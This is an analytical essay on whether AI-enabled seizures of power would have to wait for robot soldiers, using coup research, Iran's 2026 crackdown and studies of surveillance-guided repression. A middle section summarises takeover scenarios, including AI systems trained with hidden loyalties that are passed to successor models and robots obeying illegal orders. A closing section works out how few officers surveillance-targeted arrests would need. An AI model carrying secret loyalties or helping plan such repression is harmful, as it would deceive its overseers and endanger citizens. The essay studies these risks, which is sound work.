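# Would AI-Enabled Power Concentration Have to Wait for Robots?

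## The human-enforcer check and what robots would change

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain power over one or more countries that nobody else can check. The group might be a head of state and a few aides, a circle of officers, or the executives of an AI company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is one of the fullest treatments of the danger. It starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers supply military force, civil servants carry out policy, and a broad workforce produces the wealth that pays for both.

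Rulers need many soldiers, police and officials to enforce their orders, and these people can refuse, leak, desert or mutiny. The limit this places on rulers is the human-enforcer check. A machine that could do a soldier's work might obey one person whatever the order, so many accounts of AI-enabled tyranny depend on when such machines arrive. Whether a would-be ruler has to wait for them depends on what enforcers provide and what they can withhold.

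### What enforcers supply

Most obviously, human enforcers provide manpower. A government facing crowds in many towns at once, as Iran's did in January 2026, needs enough people to send to all of them.

They can also refuse orders. Forethought says human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers may decline to fire, and officials can resist more quietly by delaying an order or using their discretion in how they carry it out. Refusing, deserting and changing sides are all forms of defection, and the possibility of defection constrains rulers even when nobody defects. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that leaders who depend on human helpers need a plausible ideology or justification for each move, so they can seldom grab power openly.

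Human enforcers are also witnesses, and one frightened participant is enough to leak the plan. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, which makes secrecy virtually impossible. Forethought expects that the state would notice and shut the project down long before it could challenge a national military.

Automation can affect these functions differently. Surveillance software might let 500 police officers do the work of 5,000. That leaves fewer people to leak or refuse, but each does a larger share of the work, so a single walkout would hurt the ruler more. Much of an official's job is reading, deciding and writing, which software can take over without robots. Forethought worries about this most in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

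AI could shrink the human-enforcer check without removing it, because a ruler might still need a cadre, the small human force that would remain necessary if AI did the rest. The check is removed only when the ruler needs nobody whose refusal could matter. For robots to replace the cadre, they would have to obey the ruler and keep working without human help. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work, describes the dangerous case as an autonomous army that operates without human cooperation and also maintains itself. If the robots depend on human mechanics, those mechanics can walk out. Designers could also train the robots to refuse unlawful orders, or split command over them among many officers. But they could do neither, and Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow military robots that simply follow the commander in chief.

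Keeping power also makes different demands from seizing it, because a ruler has to hold it for years against opponents, allies and successors. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Naunihal Singh described how Lieutenant Colonel Damiba deposed Burkina Faso's president in January 2022, and other officers deposed Damiba eight months later. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one, because the country could not function without the cooperation of people outside the army. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to weaken that restraint by replacing the people who will not cooperate.

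### How a few troops can take a state

History suggests that a small force can be enough to seize power. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why some coups succeed. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards whoever was more likely to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Orbach's 2017 review of the book, describes two older ideas that Singh was arguing against. One is that a coup is a battle, won by the faster, more secretive and tactically better side. The other is that it is a sort of violent election among officers.

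Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else seems about to choose. A soldier who dislikes the government obeys it anyway, expecting that colleagues would arrest a mutineer, and the colleagues, who may dislike the government just as much, would make the arrest for the same reason. The plotters therefore have to change what soldiers expect of one another. They seize a broadcaster and announce that the army has already joined them, which matters far more than whether their cause is just. They also occupy a few well-known buildings. When nobody speaks up against them, the announcement looks true. Singh calls this "making a fact", a phrase that Australian Outlook highlighted in its review. In a simpler version, the plotters gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and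 wait to see whether anyone objects.

Fear of bloodshed helps the plotters. Singh told Democracy Paradox that officers sometimes back the side that is starting to win, even though they prefer the other, because they fear causing a civil war.

This is how a minority can beat a majority. If two thirds of an army back the incumbent and all of them know it, the remaining third loses. But in Davidson's example on AXRP, a plotter with a tenth of the army can still win by storming the right buildings and silencing the key commanders, because the majority has no safe way to find out that it is a majority. Forethought's report likewise notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could prevent others from intervening.

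It also works in the other direction. In Singh's account, as Orbach relays it, the Soviet junta of 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the word that soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters, almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off the attack on parliament without testing whether they would.

Orbach broadly accepts the coordination theory but questions how widely it applies. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the sample begins in 1950, so it omits the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. In Germany in July 1944, both plotters and loyalists assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, the rebels' prospects collapsed once the emperor ordered the army to put them down. The Turkish rebels of 2016 seized a major television station and broadcast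 from it, but they failed after President Erdogan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases seem to amend the theory more than they refute it. Officers still want to be on the winning side, but ideology, civilians and rival channels of information all affect who they expect to win.

A plotter needs active help from fairly few people, which complicates the human-enforcer check because a small force of either robots or humans might be enough. But the plotter also needs everyone else, who are still human, to stand aside.

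Forethought reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, citing Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. Their definition covers illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the count is almost no guide to how long they kept it after that. Most attempts are bloodless. About half succeed, according to *coups and regimes*, a teaching page that uses the same data and counts 491 attempts since 1950.

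Powell and Thyne's count excludes plots, rumours and 52 cases in which leaders extended their own power. Such a case is usually called a self-coup or executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on the office from inside the government. The 200 cases that were counted show that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, but not that they would be enough in a rich democracy like the United States. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups cluster in poorer countries, in countries with a history of coups, and in regimes somewhere between settled democracy and settled autocracy. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so the same coordination game has a much safer outcome.

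### A test for the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the slowest requirement, the one whose earlier or later arrival would change the date of the outcome. Robots able to replace soldiers and police are a binding constraint if their arriving five years later, with all else the same, would change the date of power concentration.

If a five-year delay in robots would delay the power grab by the full five years, robots are the binding constraint. If it would not delay the power grab at all, the plotters were waiting for something else, such as better AI or control of the right office, and robots don't affect the date, even if a ruler might find them useful. The effect could also fall in between. The same five-year delay might set a plotter back only two years if a slower route through human helpers opens up in the meantime.

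Seizing power and keeping it need to be considered separately, because robots may be necessary for one but not the other. A small group might take a capital without robots and then lose it to a rival group, as happened in Burkina Faso.

All else may not stay the same, however. Forethought expects that once AI can automate research on AI software and hardware, progress may speed up so much that many powerful capabilities appear at around the same time. If robotics were one of them, the period in which a ruler had superhuman planners but no robot soldiers could be short. Whether power concentration has to wait for robots would then matter much less than if the gap were long.

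### Robots in late 2026

AI is currently much better at cognitive work than at general physical work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February assessment for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots that mainly navigate, such as delivery robots and inspection drones, were already in commercial use. Most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory, with warehouse picking the main exception. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but the bigger obstacle was transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article in October, the most advanced systems are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. That data is scarce. Language models are trained on trillions of text fragments, while the largest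 robot datasets contain about a million recorded episodes, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Even so, investment is growing. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that venture funding for robots with human-like bodies had more than doubled the record set in 2025. Shipments are also growing quickly from a low base, with an estimated 16,500 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, up 347% on a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Coefficient Giving thinks the data shortage could ease quickly as more robots go to work.

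Enforcement involves both kinds of task. To arrest someone in a flat, a robot would have to handle an unwilling person in a room it had never seen, which is very different from warehouse picking. Watching a street from the air is mostly navigation, and so is attacking a target, up to a point. Stanford University's review describes drones and gun-carrying ground vehicles that are already changing warfare. But people operate many of these machines remotely, and Black (2026) notes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that a human with a remote control is usually behind staged videos of humanoids too. Remotely operated machines protect enforcers and may reduce the number a ruler needs, but their operators can still refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

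### The routes that need no robot fleet

Six other routes compete with a robot force:

- AI surveillance could tell a small force whom to look for, so that targeted repression (arresting or harming chosen individuals) replaces force against whole crowds or groups.
- Wealth from AI could pay a cadre well, while AI systems watched its members for signs of defection.
- A group in control of power, water or communications could practise remote coercion, which means forcing compliance by cutting off services, money or identity, with no force on the spot.
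- Through lockout, a ruler could apply remote coercion to a named person or group by disabling their accounts, permits or digital identity.
- Decisive new weapons could serve for compellence, the use of a threat to make someone act, as against deterrence, which stops them from acting.
- A leader could win offices, allies and voters with the help of AI, and then dismantle the checks from inside in an executive coup.

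Several of these have the same weakness, because people may be able to live, trade and organise offline, outside the systems a ruler uses to control them.

Few authors hold outright that power must wait for robots or that robots are irrelevant. Forethought is most concerned about the wide deployment of fully autonomous military systems, but the same report argues that AI would raise the risk of conventional coups, and of elected leaders slowly removing checks on their power, even if no military deployed such systems. Coefficient Giving writes that physical routes to harm now run mostly through humans, that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree, and that fully capable robots would change this entirely. It adds that systems far short of a robot army could be catastrophic, for instance one able to attack world leaders. Much of its argument concerns AI systems taking over for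 themselves, which is a different case from a human ruler using AI. Neither text contains the claim that a human ruler has to wait for robots.

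## The case that power must wait for robots

Rulers need people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. This human-enforcer check is a good argument that power must wait for robots. Surveillance, money, control of the banks and superhuman planning let a ruler get more out of each enforcer, but somebody still has to make the arrests. A camera network can produce a list of ten thousand names, but the list is useless if the police won't knock on the doors. High pay buys obedience only until a rival offers more or the paymaster looks likely to lose. All these tools make enforcers more effective, but they achieve nothing if every enforcer refuses. A robot that could make the arrest itself would remove the need for an officer who might refuse.

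The argument is stronger if Singh is right that coups are coordination games, because a rumour can then make an obedient army desert its ruler within a day. Robots that obeyed one commander whatever happened would be immune to this. They would also give human soldiers less reason to desert, because the ruler's defeat looks less likely if everyone knows that, say, a tenth of the army cannot change sides. A ruler might therefore get much of the benefit of robots well before they replace most soldiers.

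Forethought extends the argument to the period after a takeover. Once AI workers could break a strike, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped with the coup. Until then, those allies would have some leverage, so the ruler's power would become unchecked only when AI workers could replace them.

### Taking over an automated army

Forethought describes four ways in which a small group could use military AI to seize power.

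The simplest case is a flaw in the command structure. An army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state then gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. Training the robots to obey the head of state might have looked reasonable, since the head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces. Today's military AI also follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether those instructions are lawful, and many people may be reluctant to hand that judgement to a machine.

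Secret loyalties would give control to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. The executive would have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation would build it into the next until one was running the army's weapons. Developers can already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions. In 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover, but it expects later versions to be much harder to find, especially if one company is so far ahead that no outsider can audit its work.

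An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also disable some of the autonomous forces and take control of the rest. This would be easier if a single AI project had designed most of them and reused its software, because a few flaws would then give access to the whole arsenal.

All three of these plans need the state to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, though not throughout the army. When the plans become possible therefore depends on military purchasing as well as robotics, because even if robot soldiers worked perfectly in a laboratory, a plotter would have none to command or hack until the military deployed them.

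Someone with exclusive access to AI that can do weapons research could build up forces quickly and secretly, without relying on what the state has bought, by designing an arsenal and making it in automated factories. In Forethought's example, a chief executive's company already owns factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the robots build an army of tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials and then patrol the capital. This plan needs more from robotics than the others in one respect, because human factory workers might reveal it and robots would have to replace them. The weapons could be simpler, since attack drones mostly have to navigate, so the factory robots may be harder to develop than the drones.

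Forethought also suggests a safeguard that would deliberately keep human enforcers. Autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens, and only the human army would be responsible for dealing with a domestic insurrection. This safeguard depends on human soldiers being a check worth keeping, an assumption that events in Iran severely tested in January 2026.

### Iran in January 2026

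After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women kept defying the code and that the cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining the largest protests since 1979. It attributes the government's survival to extreme violence. Because the cameras were meant to enforce a dress code, the episode is weak evidence about what a system built to predict unrest could do. But it does suggest that identifying the people in a crowd is not enough to disperse it.

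The protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and spread to all 31 provinces. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter*, a rights group's record of the first fifty days, lists 682 protest locations in 203 cities. The government was conciliatory at first. President Pezeshkian acknowledged a right to demonstrate, replaced the head of the central bank and offered the poorest a small stipend, according to RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, an analysis by a British defence think tank.

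That approach did not last. On 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that rioters should be "put in their place". Five days later the authorities shut down communications across the country, and the killing escalated soon afterwards. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the National Security Council reportedly ordered a crackdown "without any restraint" on 9 January.

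Police special units, plainclothes agents, the Revolutionary Guards (a parallel military built to be loyal to the regime) and the Basij, a militia under the Guards, carried out the crackdown. Witnesses in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis told UN investigators that they saw security forces fire on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. In Fardis, the forces chased protesters into an alley and shot them. More than 200 injured people reportedly reached one Tehran hospital in a single hour. *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran*, from the Polish research institute OSW, concluded that the violence after 8 and 9 January effectively ended the protests. Any demonstrations in the following days were local.

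This took many people. The political scientist Vali Nasr told Nakhoul (2026), in *Why Iran's clerical establishment still holds as protests rage*, that the Guards and the Basij together number close to one million. That is about one member for every 90 of Iran's 90 million people, although the figure covers everyone in the two organisations, not only those who went onto the streets. The authorities apparently still wanted more force. According to OSW, they used regular Guards units against crowds, sent the army to protect government buildings and reportedly brought in up to 5,000 Shia militiamen from Iraq. They may have wanted foreign fighters partly because these men would not be facing their own neighbours.

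Counts of the dead differ widely, partly because Iran refused to let the UN investigators in. The state's figure comes from its Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans. HRANA included only deaths it could verify. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, also published a documented minimum in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), and warned that it was well below the group's own assessment of the real number. OSW relied on what it called "moderate estimates", and its figure for demonstrators is close to the total of the deaths HRANA had confirmed by 18 January and those it was still checking. A UK government bulletin, *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives a wide range. The highest claim came from Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based abroad. L'Orient Today reported that claim with a warning that nobody had been able to verify it.

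| Who counted | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state, 21 January | 3,117 | Includes security forces and 690 people it called rioters |
| Iran Human Rights, 22 January | At least 3,428 | Documented killings of protesters |
| HRANA, first fifty days | 7,007 | Confirmed deaths, including 207 military and government personnel; another 11,744 cases under review |
| OSW, January | About 13,500 | About 13,000 demonstrators and 500 security personnel |
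| *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* | 12,000 to 20,000 | Mostly protesters, by mid-January |
| Iran International, late January | More than 36,500 | Killings by security forces on 8 and 9 January alone |

In September the UN mission concluded that the killings had happened "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that many of the abuses amounted to crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The argument about enforcers does not depend on which count is right, because even the state's figure is about three times the toll that OSW gives for Iran's deadliest earlier protests, in 2019–2020.

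Nearly all the enforcers seem to have obeyed. In RAND's *Protests in Iran* (14 January 2026), the political scientist Raphael Cohen saw no sign of splits between the army, the Guards and the Basij. RUSI found few credible signs of high-level defections.

Some individuals reportedly refused to take part. The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* relayed a Kurdish rights group's claim that the regime had arrested dozens of officers in the city of Kermanshah for refusing to fire. Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Soldier sentenced to death for refusing to shoot protesters* (2026) named a young soldier, Javid Khales, who faced execution for the same refusal. A member of the Guards told The Media Line, through an intermediary, that he had stopped going to work on 8 January. The blackout may have hidden other cases. But an organisation of a million people can lose dozens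 or even hundreds of them and keep shooting. Singh's theory also helps to explain why these refusals did not spread.

Iran's forces had particular reasons to hold together. Heather Williams, another of the RAND experts, pointed out that veterans of the Iran–Iraq war lead them and that they have a very high tolerance for violence. She thinks every such force has a breaking point, but that reaching Iran's would probably take a lot of bloodshed. The government also told its forces they were fighting foreign-backed terrorists, which RUSI thinks made it easier to order lethal force.

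An earlier Iranian government fell after its army stopped working for it. RSIS's *Evaluating the Prospects of Regime Change in Iran* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the mass defection of soldiers and generals in 1979 as the final straw for the Shah.

### When enforcers refuse

More recently, three governments fell within about fifteen months of one another after armed forces declined to save them.

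In Bangladesh, protests over quotas for government jobs turned into an uprising in July 2024. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died, most of them shot by security forces. At the start of August, the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India on 5 August. Many of the police had stayed loyal to the end, but the army's refusal was enough to bring her down. If robots that answered to Hasina had been enforcing the curfew, the commanders' decision would have mattered much less.

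Nepal's government fell faster. On 8 September 2025 police killed 19 people at demonstrations against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took control of the streets that night and then helped negotiate an interim government. This is the least clear of the three cases, because the army mostly stood aside rather than changing sides, and Oli resigned so quickly that it is hard to say what its commanders would have done if he had tried to stay.

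In October 2025, after weeks of protests in Madagascar that began over water and power cuts, an army unit called CAPSAT announced that it would refuse orders to shoot and joined the demonstrators. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. Protesters had forced him out, but the soldiers who could refuse to shoot decided who replaced him, and within a week a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, was president. The same unit had helped Rajoelina into office in 2009.

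Three cases chosen because governments fell cannot show how often defection matters. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan also recorded whether the security forces defected, by which they meant a large-scale failure to carry out orders, not the occasional desertion. The refusals reported from Iran in January 2026 would fall well short of that. Campaigns that produced large-scale defections were much more likely to succeed, and large nonviolent campaigns were especially likely to produce them.

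It is harder to say how much of that success was due to defection. The data include defections up to the end of a campaign, so they include soldiers who left because the government was already losing. If Singh is right that soldiers follow the likely winner, many defections should be of this kind. An economic collapse or a lost war could also turn the army against a government and bring the government down in other ways.

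The choice of cases probably also leaves the most obedient forces underrepresented. When police crush a protest in its first week, it may never grow large enough to enter the data, and where everybody knows that the soldiers will shoot, people may not come out at all. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledged that failed nonviolent campaigns are harder to find and had outside experts check their list, but the experts could not add uprisings that never began. In Bangladesh, the army's refusal came just before the government fell, which is some evidence that the refusal helped cause the fall.

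### What loyal humans can already do

The obvious reply is that Iran's rulers won without robots. The crackdown would probably have ended the same way if robot police had been five years closer or five years further away, so the timing of robots did not determine whether the regime kept power. Its ability to repress people also survived Khamenei, who died in the US and Israeli air strikes that began on 28 February. In October, Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) found that the government had withstood months of attacks and was still tracking down dissidents. Many Iranians said that fear was keeping people off the streets.

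Evidence beyond Iran also suggests that governments can manage with human enforcers. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, a steep fall from the earlier rate. Chenoweth attributed much of the decline to weaknesses in the movements, but no government in that decade had robots to use against protesters.

Someone who thinks power must wait for robots can answer that few plotters have forces as loyal as those of Iran's rulers. The Islamic Republic has spent more than four decades building its security forces, and hundreds of thousands of people have a stake in its survival. An AI company's chief executive has no such following and could not recruit one in secret. A president in a settled democracy commands a large army but could not count on it for a coup. If robots are their only alternative to a loyal army, a five-year delay in robots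 could delay a takeover by most of those five years.

Iran's rulers also still depend on their enforcers. The Guards kept fighting after Khamenei's death, which suggests that they serve a system, and their own place in it, more than any one person. A force like that can protect a regime for decades, but it can also remove a leader it no longer wants. Loyal humans were enough to keep the dictatorship in power, but its leader still relied on a million people who could in principle refuse his orders.

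The government needed so many people because crowds appeared in some 200 cities, and a government that meets crowds with force needs armed men in all of them. If it could find the organisers early enough to stop the crowds from forming, it would need far fewer enforcers, and the case that power must wait for robots would be weaker.

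## How small a force surveillance-guided repression would need

A march of 50,000 people may begin with a few hundred who choose the date, run the group chats and persuade others that enough people will come. Stopping the march once it is under way takes thousands of armed officers, but arresting each organiser a week earlier takes only a handful, who may know nothing about the person except an address. If AI could identify the organisers, a small cadre might be enough to prevent the march.

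Russian police already practice a crude form of surveillance-guided repression. A Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases showed that cameras and facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of people, according to The Signal's *The other AI* (2023), an interview with the political scientist Steven Feldstein. At first the police were looking for people who had already demonstrated, but after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they began to intercept people before they could demonstrate.

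### Why better information leads to more arrests

Dictators often don't know who their opponents are, because people who fear arrest pretend to be loyal. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) offers a theory of how surveillance changes this. A ruler faces a few radicals, who might start a protest, and many moderates, who might join one. If the ruler can't tell them apart, the cheapest policy is to keep the moderates content with benefits that everyone receives, such as welfare and public services. Radicals would cost too much to win over, but they can't do much without the moderates. Once surveillance makes radicals easy to find, arresting them costs less than paying everybody. Better surveillance should therefore bring more targeted repression and less generous public spending.

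Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the government introduced in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A later stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Some counties received each stage years before others, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in repression in counties that had the system and subtracts the change over the same years in counties that did not. The result is reliable only if repression would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the system. The number of political prisoners had changed almost identically in both groups before the cameras arrived, which supports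 that assumption.

The first stage led counties to spend between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. The range comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. In the counties with cameras, the number of political prisoners nearly doubled. The average county detained 0.13 a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, or roughly 66 more prisoners a year across all 660 pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, since the database contains only cases that human rights groups heard about. By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not tell which.

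The security budgets in Xu's data leave out most of the cost of the surveillance system, which the central government paid for. The additional money went to the local bodies that act on the information, so better surveillance seems to have given enforcers more to do. But the budget data end in 2007, about two years after the system was complete, so they might show only a burst of work on a new list of suspects that later died down.

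Surveillance is only half of the picture, because phones and social media also help people organise. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled both effects together. The government chooses an amount of preventive effort, r, and the opposition chooses an amount of organising effort, p. S(r) is the chance that the government stifles the opposition before it can organise. G(p) is the chance that an opposition which does organise brings the government down. The probability that the government falls is therefore:

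(1 − S(r)) × G(p)

The government and the opposition each weigh their chance of winning against the resources they must spend, and better technology makes both prevention and organising easier. The government always responds with more prevention, partly because prevention takes fewer resources and partly because it has more reason to stop a more capable opposition. The opposition has conflicting incentives, because organising is easier but the police are more likely to stop it before it succeeds.

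So S always rises with better technology, while G can rise or fall. Suppose S rises from 50% to 80% and G from 30% to 40%. The government's chance of falling drops from 15% to 8%. If S rises only to 60% and G doubles to 60%, the chance of falling rises to 24%. More surprisingly, Dragu and Lupu found that governments would step up prevention even if a technology helped only the opposition.

Dragu and Lupu also point out that studies of established movements make governments look weaker than they are, because these studies leave out movements that the police stifled early. Chenoweth and Stephan's data leave them out too.

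The model gives good reason to expect more preventive repression, but not to think that 200 people could carry it out. Dragu and Lupu mention that rulers have to pay their agents and that agents may disobey, but they treat both problems as part of the government's costs, and no police force in the model can change sides.

### Whether surveillance prevents protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. It first shows that police buy more of the technology after unrest. This makes it misleading to simply compare protests in places with more and less of it, since the protests may have led the police to buy it.

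To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They found that the same weather produced less unrest in prefectures, areas of about four million people on average, where the police had already bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the police systems mattered and not just a richer or better-run local government.

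The main estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 9,267 events in the data were local protests, demands and threats, and few put the government in any danger.

*AI-tocracy* also contains the most direct evidence that AI can replace enforcers. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. But these figures cover new hires, not the size of the whole force.

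Surveillance could prevent protest through deterrence or pre-emption, which need very different numbers of enforcers. Deterrence needs almost nobody, because people might see a camera and stay at home. Pre-emption needs people to act on the data, as when police use it to find organisers and intervene. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper on a conference programme in August 2026, separates the two by combining the locations of 136,330 protests in China with 8.2 million street-view images, which a computer searched for cameras. Cameras discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may simply have moved a few streets away. Cities with more cameras did not have reliably fewer protests overall, but cities with facial recognition did, especially if they also had many cameras.

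That is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways, but it fits the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras alone do little. Deterrence may also wear off. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), another study of China, argues that surveillance makes people more compliant in daily life but that the effect fades as they get used to it. If surveillance suppresses dissent mainly through pre-emption rather than deterrence, a ruler still needs enforcers, however good the cameras are.

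### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian, cited earlier on Iran's street cameras, doubt that AI can reliably pick out the right people. A predictive system gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the threshold is low, the police are swamped with alerts and arrest many harmless people, which angers their families, but if it is high, the police miss real organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect governments to swing between the two mistakes, tightening control around sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash.

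They think the dilemma will survive better AI, mainly because organisers are so rare that even a very accurate system will flag far more innocent people than organisers. The targets also adapt, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so the system keeps learning from behaviour that has already changed. And local officials distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

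This is a good argument against a system that claims to find every future dissident in a population. But Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic, because greater accuracy would change it a great deal. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag only ten innocent people in a country of 10 million. That kind of accuracy depends on whether the data contain enough to tell an organiser from someone who merely complains a lot, and nobody outside the security services seems to know how close current systems come to making that distinction.

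Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is much better at identifying a person the police already suspect. Secret police usually start with people who have been to a protest or know someone who has, rather than with the whole population.

Digital surveillance may also provoke less backlash than expected. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) uses an experiment with Chinese college students to argue that digital surveillance offends people less than surveillance in person, because no human being intrudes on their private lives. But the students were reacting to descriptions of surveillance, and a wrongful arrest would presumably offend them more.

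### A force-size calculation

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a country of 10 million, that means 1,000 organisers. The system would correctly flag 990 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be organisers.

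Now suppose the ruler runs everyone on the list through a second check that is also 99% accurate and whose errors are independent of the first screen's. The list would then contain about 980 organisers and only 1,000 innocent people.

If a team of six officers makes two arrests a day, it makes 60 in 30 days, or ten per officer. The ruler would need roughly 10,000 officers to arrest everyone on the original list and about 200 to arrest everyone on the checked list. The same arithmetic gives very different forces under other assumptions:

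| Assumption | People to arrest | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One 99% screen of the whole population | 100,980 | About 10,000 |
| The same, with an independent 99% check | 1,980 | About 200 |
| The check repeats 20% of the false alarms | About 21,000 | About 2,100 |
| An independent check, but every arrest on one day | 1,980 | About 5,900 |
| One screen with a higher threshold, which finds 70% of organisers and wrongly flags 0.01% of other people | About 1,700 | About 170 |
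| One 99% screen of 50,000 existing suspects, who include 800 organisers | About 1,280 | About 130 |

The figure of 200 depends heavily on the check being independent, and it probably would not be. If both systems use phone records and movements, they will make many of the same mistakes. Both will flag an organiser's sister, a defence lawyer and a journalist, because they all talk to organisers. Both may miss an organiser who leaves the phone at home. If the check repeats even a fifth of the original false alarms, the ruler needs ten times as many officers.

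Human investigators could provide a more independent check by interviewing neighbours or visiting a workplace. But if each case took one investigator a day, checking 100,980 people within 30 days would take about 3,400 investigators, far more than the 200 officers making the arrests. Investigators might also be afraid to clear someone who later turned out to be an organiser. AI could do part of this work by reading a suspect's messages closely instead of just scoring them, but it would still rely on data that the suspect may have learned not to produce.

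A month may also be far too long, because after the first few arrests the remaining organisers will hide or bring the protest forward. Arresting everyone on the checked list in a single day would take about 5,900 officers at the same rate. A ruler could borrow ordinary police for the day, but then many more people would know about the operation in advance.

Raising the threshold, or screening only existing suspects, keeps the force small but misses more organisers. In the table, the higher threshold misses 300 of the 1,000 organisers, and screening only existing suspects misses about 200. Whether that is too many depends on how easily the missed organisers can find one another and carry on.

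The calculation also leaves out prisons. If one guard is on duty for every ten prisoners, and each post takes five guards to fill around the clock, 1,980 prisoners would need about 1,000 guards, five times the number of arresting officers. The 100,980 people on the unchecked list would need about 50,000 guards. A ruler who wanted the arrests to look legal would also need prosecutors and judges. House arrest, travel bans and warnings from an officer at the door would require fewer staff.

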